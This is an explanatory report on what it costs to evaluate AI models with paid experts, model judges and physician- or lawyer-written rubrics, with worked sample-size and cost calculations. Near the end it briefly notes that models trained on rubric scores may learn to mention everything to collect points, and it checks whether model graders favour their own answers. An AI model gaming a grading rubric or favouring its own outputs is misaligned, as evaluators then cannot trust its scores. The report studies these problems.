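An organisation that hires its own judges knows who they are and can show every model equally often, which avoids several problems of a public ranking, but it has to pay for each verdict. An AI judge may cost a few cents per comparison and a professional more than $200, so price often limits how many expert comparisons a study contains, and therefore how small a difference between models it can detect.

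### Who pays for a free vote

Arena doesn't pay its voters, to protect the ranking, according to TBPN Digest (2026), but generating the answers they see still costs money. LMSYS, where Chatbot Arena began, covers its computing costs with donations from sponsors that include NVIDIA and Google Cloud. The company that runs Arena today pays for model access and computing, according to Sacra's investor research report *Arena as Nielsen for LLMs*. When Arena became a company, it expected AI companies to want neutral evaluation services. They now buy these services, and that revenue, along with investors' money, pays for the site that visitors use for free.

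The two answers in a text battle cost 1.5 cents to generate if each has 500 tokens and the provider charges $15 per million tokens written. Arena gets about one vote for every eight or nine conversations, so at that price a vote costs around 13 cents. Work sessions cost much more. The median for Claude Opus 5.5 on Agent Arena is $6.17 per task.

### The price of one verdict

A model judge's price depends on how much it reads and writes. Suppose it reads 4,000 tokens at $3 per million and writes 500 at $15 per million:

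4,000 × $3/1,000,000 + 500 × $15/1,000,000 = $0.0195

That is about 2 cents, or 4 cents to judge the answers in both orders. These prices are assumptions, and a small model would cost less.

Professional work costs more to judge because it comes with long files. In OpenAI's GDPval study, Patwardhan and colleagues valued the professional's time at an average of $361 per task, 474 times what GPT-5 cost. GPT-5 therefore cost about 76 cents per task, and it took about 4.5 minutes. A model judge has to read the same files and two finished pieces of work but writes less, so a verdict probably costs around a dollar.

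Expert comparisons are expensive mainly because they take a long time. The Berkeley students who checked Arena votes in 2024 needed three to five minutes per battle, and the Remote Labor Index's evaluators averaged 11.4 minutes. In GDPval, experts spent 109 minutes on average the first time they graded a task. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) calculates that this is 27% of the 404 minutes a professional needs to do the task. The same paper notes that GDPval's estimates of time saved assume perfect review, but experts may still miss errors after 109 minutes.

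### What experts earn

Mercor, which recruits professionals to train and test AI models, says its average contracted rate is $90 an hour. Fortune (2026) reported an average of $86 in January. The average for AI trainers of all kinds is much lower, at $31 an hour, according to Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary*.

Pay varies with the work as well as the profession. The table shows rates from six undated Mercor job postings: *Medical Expert*, *Legal Expert* for scarce specialisms, *Legal Aid / Staff Attorney (Civil Legal Services Expert)*, *Legal Expert* for benchmark writers, *STEM PhDs and Technical Domain Experts* and *Generalist (Must own MacBook)*.

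| Work advertised | Hourly pay |
|---|---|
| Lawyers in scarce specialisms, comparing AI work | $150–156 |
| Physicians with at least two years of US practice | $130–180 |
| Legal aid lawyers, reviewing AI analyses | $120 |
| Lawyers, writing tasks for a benchmark | $70–90 |
| PhDs and technical experts, writing difficult problems | $55–80 |
| Generalists with a degree | $50–60 |

A science PhD therefore adds surprisingly little to the generalist's rate, while a medical licence more than doubles it.

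News reports tend to feature higher figures. Bloomberg Law's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) reported that companies such as Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing paid some professionals hundreds of dollars an hour. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (October 2026) listed advertised rates of $400 for civil rights attorneys, $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) gave the highest figure, $1,000 an hour. These rates are a poor basis for a budget because they describe the best-paid roles.

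Experts' pay can depend more on the platform than on the profession. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* tracks advertised pay on public job boards. In early December 2026, the median for medical and nursing roles was $180 an hour at Handshake AI and $37 at Invisible. For roles in law, medicine and finance open to US residents, it was $300 at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. Outlier AI's *Radiologists Needed for AI Training* (2026) offers up to $120, while radiologists could earn up to $375 at Mercor, according to a Financial Times profile summarised by Ben's Bites. Some of these gaps reflect differences in seniority or in the work, so a lower rate may mean a less experienced judge.

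### What clients pay

The client pays more than the expert receives. Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to its contractors, according to The Information's account of its finances, cited in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). On average, then, the client pays about $135 for every $90 a contractor receives.

GDPval's published cost is much lower. Patwardhan and colleagues use the median US wage for each occupation, which puts 109 minutes of review at $86, or about $47 an hour. They acknowledge that this probably understates the market cost of experts this experienced. At Mercor's averages, the same review would earn the expert $164 and cost the client $245.

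| Judge and material | Time per comparison | Cost to the organiser |
|---|---|---|
| Model judge, short answers | Seconds | About 2 cents |
| Model judge, professional work | Minutes | About $1 |
| Expert, short answers | 4 minutes | $9 |
| Expert, freelance project | 11.4 minutes | $26 |
| Expert, first review of a GDPval task | 109 minutes | $245 |

The expert rows all assume $135 an hour, so their costs differ only because of the time required. Professional work costs 27 times as much as short answers, while hiring a $180 expert instead of a $90 one doubles the cost.

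Clients could pay more even if experts' pay does not rise. Mercor expects its gross margin to grow from 33% in the second quarter of 2026 to 56% in 2030. At a 56% margin, if contractors' pay were Mercor's only direct cost, a client would pay about $205 for an hour that earns the expert $90.

### How many judgements a study needs

Suppose experts prefer model A to model B in 55% of all possible comparisons. A study of 20 comparisons could easily put B ahead by chance. Researchers usually plan for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, and accept a 5% risk of announcing a difference when there is none. The number of judgements they need is approximately:

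n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × 0.25 / (true win rate − 0.5)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.842 from the 80% power. The 0.25 is the variance of a single verdict between two equal models. For a 55% win rate, this gives 7.85 × 0.25 / 0.05² = 785 judgements. (The 617 questions that Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculated for the same win rate match a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in only one direction.)

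The table compares a simple assumption of one hour and $100 per judgement with the costs worked out above:

| True win rate | Judgements | At $100 each | Short answers, $9 each | GDPval tasks, $245 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 196 | $20,000 | $1,800 | $48,000 |
| 55% | 785 | $78,000 | $7,100 | $192,000 |
| 52% | 4,900 | $490,000 | $44,000 | $1.2 million |

Halving a model's lead over 50% quadruples the cost of detecting it. If experts were as evenly split between the two leading models of November 2026 as Arena's voters were, establishing which model they preferred would take about 19,000 judgements and cost $4.7 million for work like GDPval's. Few buyers would think that worth paying. Expert comparison is affordable for finding out whether one model is clearly better at a particular job.

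These are minimum figures. If a quarter of the verdicts are ties and the researchers leave them out, they need about 261 comparisons to get 196 with a winner. The formula also covers only one pair of models, and ten models form 45 pairs.

It also assumes that the judgements are independent, which they are not if several experts judge the same task. GDPval's nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks add up to 1,980 per model, but a task that suits the model may earn it nine wins. If verdicts on the same task have a correlation of 0.3, a standard correction gives:

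1,980 / (1 + 8 × 0.3) = 582 independent judgements

The 1,980 comparisons, at a little over an hour each, would cost a client at least $267,000 per model. Using more tasks with fewer graders on each would give a more precise win rate for the same number of comparisons, but somebody would have to write and review the extra tasks.

### Recruiting and checking experts

Credentials take time to check, and the depth of checking varies. GDPval used video interviews and background checks. Mercor asks applicants for its generalist role to submit a résumé, talk to an AI interviewer for three minutes and complete a short paid assessment. For expert roles, Fortune describes an AI interview tailored to the applicant's field, which staff then review. An interview may catch an applicant who lied about having a law degree, but it cannot show how carefully a qualified lawyer will read contracts once hired.

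A law degree may also be too broad a qualification. For the highest-paid legal reviewers in the table, Mercor asks for a specialism in sanctions and export controls, structured finance, or pharmaceutical regulation, and describes these as the project's scarcest. If only a dozen suitable people apply, one reviewer's unusual opinions can noticeably affect the result. Hiring general lawyers to reach 196 judgements would mean relying on people without the expertise the comparison needs.

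Confidentiality limits what experts can judge. The legal reviewers work on an invented case, which protects clients, but its invented documents may be more consistent and complete than a real file. GDPval excludes tasks that need personal information or proprietary software. AI developers also have trouble getting confidential material. In *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share*, Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, explains that developers hire former employees of companies such as banks because the companies don't want to hand over their data. A former banker who reconstructs a task from memory may reveal more than the bank would allow.

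Leaks can also come from the recruiting company. After a cyberattack in March 2026, Meta suspended its work with Mercor and had not resumed it by July. A hospital can avoid this risk by asking its own doctors to judge on its own computers, but it may not have enough specialists or may be unable to spare them.

Conflicts of interest arise because the same companies supply people to train models and to test them. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports that Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from AI model developers. Mercor also publishes benchmarks that rank those developers' models. One, on engineering, is a partnership with Google, whose best model came fourth, behind two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism.

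An expert may also judge a model they helped to train, which is a less visible problem. Hiding the model's name doesn't help if the expert taught it to write the kind of answer they like. The organiser can ask about previous projects, but Advisor Perspectives reports that strict non-disclosure agreements cover this work, so even an honest expert may be unable to answer.

Experts working from home can also ask a chatbot which answer is better. The client then pays $245 for a verdict that a model judge would give for a dollar. Agreement between experts doesn't rule this out, because people who consult the same chatbot will agree more often. Asking for written reasons helps only a little, since the chatbot can write those too. A better check is to include some comparisons where one answer has a serious error that common models miss, and see which experts find it.

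Finally, the models may be out of date before the study ends. At 109 minutes each, 785 judgements take 1,426 hours. Twenty experts who each work ten hours a week would finish in about seven weeks, but 4,900 judgements would take them about 45 weeks. OpenAI introduced GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September. Researchers can save all the answers on the first day so that an update doesn't change the comparison partway through, but buyers may still prefer a newer model by the time the results are ready.

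### Choosing what experts see

The easiest way to save reviewers' time is to avoid repeated reading. In the legal study advertised by Mercor, each reviewer reads one case and six AI answers, then compares five of the answers with the sixth, which serves as the reference. If the case takes 40 minutes to read and each answer takes ten, the five comparisons take 100 minutes, or 20 minutes each. Five reviewers who made one comparison each would need an hour apiece. But a reviewer who misunderstands the case may get all five verdicts wrong.

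Researchers can also compare closely matched models more often, as Chatbot Arena's creators did. The information a verdict gives about the gap between two models is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the first one wins. This is 0.25 for equal models and 0.09 when one wins 90% of the time, so a verdict on the equal pair gives nearly three times as much information. But choosing each pair based on earlier verdicts can invalidate ordinary confidence intervals. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) presents a method that accounts for this and also uses a model judge's predictions. The method stays valid even if a formula such as Bradley–Terry describes the preferences badly. Choosing pairs this way can save money when ranking twenty models, but not when a company has already narrowed its choice to two.

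Model judges can screen comparisons for experts. If several judges assess 1,000 comparisons and agree unanimously on 700, experts could examine only the other 300. This would be risky on its own, because the judges may all accept the same confidently stated mistake. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a study of this problem titled "Nine judges, two effective votes". Nine judges are worth only two independent ones if their errors have an average correlation of about 0.44.

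The experts should therefore also check a random sample of the unanimous verdicts. If they examine 70 and overturn seven, the estimated error rate is 10%, with a 95% interval from about 5% to 19%. The study would need 370 expert judgements instead of 1,000, but between 35 and 135 of the 700 unanimous verdicts could be wrong.

### Combining a few experts with a model judge

A more systematic method, prediction-powered inference, uses expert verdicts to measure and remove the judge's bias:

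1. The model judge gives a verdict on every comparison.
2. Experts judge a random sample of the same comparisons.
3. The researchers calculate how far the judge's result differs from the experts' on that sample.
4. They subtract the difference from the judge's result on all the comparisons.

For example, the judge prefers A in 62% of 2,000 comparisons. In a random sample of 200 of these, the judge prefers A in 60% and the experts prefer it in 55%. A's corrected win rate is 62% − (60% − 55%) = 57%.

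Without the correction, many cheap verdicts from an LLM judge can make a false result look certain. If experts like two models equally but the judge chooses A 53% of the time, 10,000 verdicts give a confidence interval of only about 1 point either way, so A appears to have won. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that uncorrected judges produced more false positives, and that for some kinds of rating the problem was worst when judges and people agreed closely.

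How much expert work the method saves depends on the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts', written ρ. If the judge has assessed many more comparisons than the experts, a later version of the method reduces the number of expert verdicts by a share of about ρ². When the judge and the experts each choose A about half the time, and there are no ties, ρ equals 2 × agreement − 1:

| Judge's agreement with experts | ρ² | Expert verdicts needed instead of 785 |
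|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 785 |
| 66% | 0.10 | 705 |
| 70% | 0.16 | 659 |
| 82% | 0.41 | 463 |
| 90% | 0.64 | 283 |

These savings are small with current automated judges. GDPval's automated grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, so it would save about 80 of the 785 expert verdicts. At $245 each, those 80 verdicts would cost almost $20,000, which is still more than a few thousand model verdicts would cost. But the savings also depend on the judge grading thousands of comparisons that the experts haven't seen, and GDPval has only 220 public tasks.

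*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4, at which a mixed study is worth about 1.5 times as many human verdicts. This is a sensible threshold, but it requires about 82% agreement, the most that any judge could achieve on GDPval. Disagreement between experts therefore limits the saving too. Ignoring ties, the most that any judge could save is:

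2 × (agreement between two experts) − 1

With 71% agreement, as in GDPval, even a perfect judge could save at most about 42% of the expert verdicts. For SciArena, where two researchers agreed 82% of the time, the limit is 64%. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* cites another study, which argues that a judge no more accurate than the model it tests cannot reduce the need for correct labels by more than half.

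*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) used Arena votes in place of expert verdicts to compare Claude Opus 4 with three other models. It corrected its two LLM judges using people's votes on a random 10% of battles, or about 49 votes for the largest pairing. Those votes alone would give a 90% interval of about 12 points either way. One of the judges, GPT-5.2, matched 68% of human preferences in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), which also used Arena votes in place of expert verdicts. At that rate of agreement, adding the judge's verdicts on the other 90% of battles would narrow the interval only to about 11 points. The correction is valuable because it removes bias, but it does not give the precision of several hundred human votes.

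*EnterpriseVal* (2026) is too optimistic when it suggests that a company can evaluate hundreds of outputs "while paying for tens of expert gradings". If a judge scores 200 outputs, experts grade 40 and ρ² is 0.4, the estimate is about as precise as one from 59 expert grades. For a system that succeeds 85% of the time, that gives a margin of error of ±9 points. By the paper's own calculation, detecting a 5-point gap takes about 196 outputs per measure. The paper also accepts a measure only if agreement between graders, corrected for chance, is at least 0.6. If chance agreement is 50%, GDPval's 71% agreement corresponds to about 0.42, so even carefully selected professionals would fail that test.

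*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) offers a way to calculate in advance how many human labels a study needs for a given precision. It accepts using LLM judges alone when the task is well defined and errors do little harm, but not in areas such as mental health. A company could reasonably leave comparisons of product descriptions to an LLM judge and spend its expert budget on medical advice. The experts' verdicts apply only to the answers they saw, so evaluating a new model requires new verdicts unless the experts can turn their standards into a reusable rubric.

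## Can expert judgement be written as rubrics and graded by a model?

If experts write a rubric listing what a good answer should contain, a model judge can check each new answer against it, so the experts don't have to read every answer themselves. In *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025), professionals spent 10 to 20 hours on each task, including writing the question and the rubric. That is as long as five to eleven first reviews of a GDPval task, but GDPval collects nine verdicts per task for every model it tests, so a rubric can save expert time overall by the second model.

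### How a rubric produces a score

Suppose a patient who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, asks whether ibuprofen is safe for back pain. A doctor writes four criteria, and a model judge decides which of them each answer meets:

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding with warfarin | +10 | Yes | Yes |
| Suggests paracetamol instead | +6 | Yes | No |
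| Lists signs of bleeding that need urgent care | +4 | Yes | No |
| Says that ibuprofen is safe if taken with food | −8 | Yes | No |

score = points for all the criteria an answer meets / total of the positive points

Answer A scores (10 + 6 + 4 − 8)/20, or 60%, and answer B scores 10/20, or 50%. A wins despite its dangerous advice, because its two useful additions add 10 points and the penalty subtracts only 8. An answer that met only the last criterion would score −40%.

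OpenAI's HealthBench uses this formula, and each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. A model's overall result is its average score over all conversations, and a negative average counts as zero (*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, 2026).

The wording of the criteria can change a score even if the answer stays the same. Suppose the doctor replaces the third criterion with a penalty of 4 points for leaving out the warning signs. The positive points now total 16, and answer B scores (10 − 4)/16, or 38%, instead of 50%. For some results, *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures where an answer's total falls between the lowest and highest possible totals. Answer B then scores 18/28, or 64%, with either wording.

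### HealthBench

OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025, and later benchmarks borrow much of its method. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 health conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. GPT-4.1 grades the answers.

OpenAI checked this grader on 34 criteria that apply to many conversations, including one about emergency referrals. Physicians had supplied 60,896 verdicts on whether answers met them. OpenAI reported the result as a macro-F1 score, which averages two F1 scores, one for "met" and one for "not met":

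F1 = 2 × correct / (2 × correct + wrongly given + missed)

Macro-F1 gives a low score to a grader that always returns the same verdict. If physicians consider 80 of 100 criteria met, a grader that always answers "met" agrees with them 80% of the time, but its macro-F1 is only 0.44, the average of its F1 scores for "met" (0.89) and "not met" (0). If both verdicts are equally common and the grader errs equally in both directions, macro-F1 equals the agreement rate.

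GPT-4.1 achieved a macro-F1 of 0.709 against the physicians, and *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) obtained 0.707 on a sample of the same data. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports 0.698 for a newer open model, Gemma-4-31B, and 0.672 for the physicians compared with one another. Both models therefore matched a typical physician slightly better than another physician did. As with GDPval, a better grader may still be possible. If macro-F1 behaved exactly like an agreement rate, a perfect grader could score up to about 0.79.

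The result also depends on the conversations. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), which adapts HealthBench for Japan, found the opposite on 52 of the original cases. Physicians scored 0.728 against one another, while the model graders scored 0.667 to 0.674. On the Japanese version, the best grader scored 0.851 against the final agreed verdicts, slightly worse than the two physicians, who scored 0.858 and 0.898 against the same verdicts. The physicians scored only 0.756 against each other, but that figure can't be compared with the grader's 0.851 because it doesn't use the agreed verdicts.

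A bigger gap in the evidence is that OpenAI's check covers only the shared criteria. In the large sample that *Does the Citation Matter?* graded, 85% of the criteria each applied to only one conversation. *MeditronFO* found Gemma more lenient than GPT-4.1 on these conversation-specific criteria, although the two had done about equally well in the check. HealthBench scores are therefore comparable only if the same model graded them.

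### Law, finance and science

PRBench applies the same approach to law and finance. Akyürek and colleagues at Scale AI recruited 182 professionals to write 1,100 tasks with 19,356 criteria. The lawyers all had a JD or its foreign equivalent. The finance experts had a master's degree, a CFA (a qualification for investment analysts) or at least six years' experience. A second expert reviewed each rubric, and independent experts later accepted 93.9% of the criteria as accurate and relevant. To choose a grader, the team had two experts and several models grade answers to 101 tasks. OpenAI's o4-mini did about as well as a second expert and was cheap.

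ProfBench, from NVIDIA, has 80 tasks in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting. Its 38 professionals wrote 15 to 60 criteria per task without help from language models, and reviewers asked for improvements to 41.4% of the criteria. The professionals then graded three models' answers. Two others with the same background regraded 1,127 of the verdicts.

ByteDance used models to speed up rubric writing for *Xpertbench* (April 2026). Claude Opus 4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted criteria from an expert's question and reference answer. Experts then revised and weighted the criteria, and at least one other expert reviewed the result. The benchmark has 1,346 tasks in 80 categories, and most tasks have 15 to 40 criteria.

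Its grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, is given the experts' grading of GPT-5's answer to a task before it grades another model's answer. The published results cover only 245 tasks because experts have to grade GPT-5's answer to each one first. Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 66.2% and Gemini 2.5 Pro came last of 14 models, so there is no obvious sign that the grader favours its own answers.

| Benchmark | Who wrote the criteria | Grader compared with experts | Experts compared with one another |
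|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Physicians | Macro-F1 0.71 | Macro-F1 0.67 |
| PRBench | Lawyers and finance professionals | Macro-F1 0.80 | Macro-F1 0.81 |
| ProfBench | Scientists, finance professionals and consultants | Macro-F1 0.79 (best grader) | Kappa 0.91 |
| XpertBench | Models, with revisions by experts | Agreement minus disagreement: 52% | Not reported |

Without ties, XpertBench's 52% would mean 76% agreement and 24% disagreement. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If experts consider about half the criteria met, ProfBench's kappa of 0.91 corresponds to agreement on about 96% of verdicts. PRBench's experts had a kappa of 0.59, or about 80% agreement under the same assumption.

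The graders did almost equally well on PRBench and ProfBench, but the experts agreed with each other much more on ProfBench. The graders therefore matched a second expert on PRBench but fell far short of one on ProfBench. A grader can match experts simply because the criteria are vague enough for experts to disagree about them. ProfBench's extensive revisions may have made its criteria clearer.

Specific criteria also seem to reduce some biases of model judges. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna gave its own answers an average score of 0.874 and Claude Sonnet 5's answers 0.886. Longer answers did not score higher. The test involved only two models, so it can't rule out self-preference in others.

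### MedHELM's panel of judges

MedHELM combines HELM's standardised testing with clinicians' judgement. The version in *Nature Medicine*, *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026), has 37 tests, based on a list of 121 medical tasks that 29 clinicians helped refine. Thirteen require free-text answers, such as a clinical note. Three model judges rate these answers for accuracy, completeness and clarity, which are much broader criteria than "suggests paracetamol instead".

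Twenty clinicians rated 56 of the answers on the same three criteria. The panel's ratings had an intraclass correlation of 0.47 with theirs, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The average among the clinicians was 0.43. Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *MedHELM*, the earlier preprint, give separate results for the two kinds of answer:

| Answers | Panel and clinicians | Clinicians with one another | Word overlap and clinicians |
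|---|---|---|---|
| 31 clinical notes | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| 25 answers to patients' questions | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| All 56 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.36 |

The panel did better than clinicians on patients' questions but worse on notes, where it also did worse than a program that counts words shared with a reference text. The 95% interval for its overall result runs from 0.10 to 0.69, so 56 answers are too few to establish that the panel can replace a clinician.

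A larger audit from Germany also gives reason for caution. In *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026) tested six open models as judges on hospital documents. Replacing the expert panel with model judges changed 57.2% of the ratings and 41.7% of the winners in pairwise comparisons. In letters to cancer patients, the best combination of model and instructions caught 90% of the harmful errors and the worst caught 13%. Adding detailed rules to the instructions made some judges less accurate. The audit left out the leading commercial models because privacy law restricts sending patient data to outside servers.

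Model judges do better with narrower questions. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a judge sorted answers to questions about surgery into four defined categories and agreed with physicians 93.1% of the time. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* had a panel of ten models decide whether clinical summaries contained particular facts. For one of two summary-writing systems, the panel's verdict had a kappa of 0.81 with the majority of seven physicians, compared with 0.67 for a single physician. For the other system, the panel's kappa was only about 0.02 higher than a single physician's. Checking whether a summary contains a fact is easier than judging whether it is complete, but someone first has to decide which facts matter.

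### Rubric scores and overall preferences

A grader can apply every criterion correctly and still rank answers differently from an expert who reads them as a whole. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 51 lawyers and 30 legal tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers, with instructions to make the analysis in each one "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" in respects such as depth, precision and nuance. For each task, a lawyer either scored three answers using a rubric written by legal experts or chose the better answer in each pair.

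| | Rubric | Choosing between answers |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-quality answer came out ahead | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.15 | 0.91 |
| Median time per evaluation | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

The rank correlations exaggerate the difference because they combine about 17 judgements per pair of quality levels, which can turn a modest preference into an almost perfect order. Still, the rubrics barely beat chance. In about three quarters of the single-criterion comparisons, the two answers earned the same points, so the criteria apparently missed much of what the instructions had changed.

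But the excellent answer was also the longer one in over 99% of pairs. Yang and colleagues therefore had Claude rewrite the weaker answers to be longer than the excellent ones, and 12 of the lawyers judged 300 pairs again. The excellent answer's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. If length helps a long answer as much as it hurts a short one, the win rate without the effect of length would be halfway between these, at 57%. That is only slightly above the rubrics' 54.2%, although length may have affected the rubric scores too. As with Arena's voters, some of this preference for length may be justified.

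The study is good evidence that comparing is quicker, but weaker evidence that it is more accurate, and other rubrics might have done better. Harvey, a legal AI company, supplied the tasks and rubrics. The research team included employees of Harvey and of Snorkel AI, a data company.

GPT-5.4's ranking was closer to the lawyers' when it compared answers (rank correlation 0.38) than when both it and the lawyers used the rubric (0.20). Penalties were part of the problem, because GPT-5.4 gave better answers more points for good content but also deducted more from them for supposed faults. Ignoring the deductions made its rubric scores much more accurate.

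A model can also derive the criteria from experts' preferences. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), experts judged 5,651 pairs of research reports, and a model was trained to write rubrics that would reproduce their choices. On new pairs, the preferred report scored higher under the rubrics 65.7% of the time. Experts agreed with one another 71.4% of the time, which the paper treats as a practical upper limit, but by the calculation used for GDPval the limit could be as high as 83%.

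*ClinAlign* (2026) used this approach for 7,034 medical comparisons from public datasets, including Arena's. Physicians chose the better answer, then revised a draft rubric until two of them accepted it. The physicians agreed with the original users' choices only 60% to 64% of the time, so a rubric based on the users' votes would often have rewarded answers that physicians consider worse.

### Where criteria fail

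The gaps that made Mazeika and colleagues abandon rubrics for the Remote Labor Index are hard to close. Adding criteria can cover known faults, but not new kinds of mistake. The weights given to criteria are also a matter of opinion. *GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench for giving no clear reason for ranking one point above another and for not linking its criteria to the strength of the medical evidence.

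A stricter scoring rule can stop small merits from outweighing a serious error, as they did in the warfarin example. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes PhysicianBench, a test in which a model passes a case only if it passes every check. This rule suits safety requirements, but it would be too harsh for a long report with 40 criteria.

Experts can also write bad criteria. In *FinAutoRubric* (2026), three financial analysts compared expert and model-written rubrics for 45 questions without knowing which was which, and all three preferred the model's. They worked for the organisation behind the study, so outsiders need to confirm the result. Even so, a developer could reasonably let a model write the first draft, as ByteDance did, and pay experts to correct it.

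Developers can train models to satisfy a rubric as easily as they can train them to win votes. *RAR²* (2026) uses rubric scores as training rewards. If rubrics mostly give points for what an answer mentions, a model may learn to mention everything. Bedi and colleagues say that HealthBench rewards exhaustive, cautious answers, and its successor, HealthBench Professional, adjusts scores for length. Length had a small effect in ProfBench, where GPT-5's score fell by 3 percentage points when its answers were 31% shorter. ProfBench keeps half its tasks private, and PRBench also has a private set. This prevents models from memorising the criteria, but not from learning habits that most rubrics reward.

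Some rubric criteria become wrong when a law or treatment guideline changes, and the model grader will keep applying them until someone notices. Others remain correct but stop distinguishing between models once every model meets them. The best scores on PRBench's subset of hard questions in 2025 were 39% in finance and 37% in law, but those questions will become easier for newer models too.

*RubricsTree* (2026) proposes a set of health criteria that experts can keep revising. Scores based on these criteria had an intraclass correlation of 0.876 with those of six health experts, compared with 0.291 for a set of general principles already in commercial use. Much of that gain may come from using specific criteria instead of general principles, and experts could write specific criteria without a system for continuous revision. Keeping the criteria current still takes expert time, but far less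 than judging every new model's answers.
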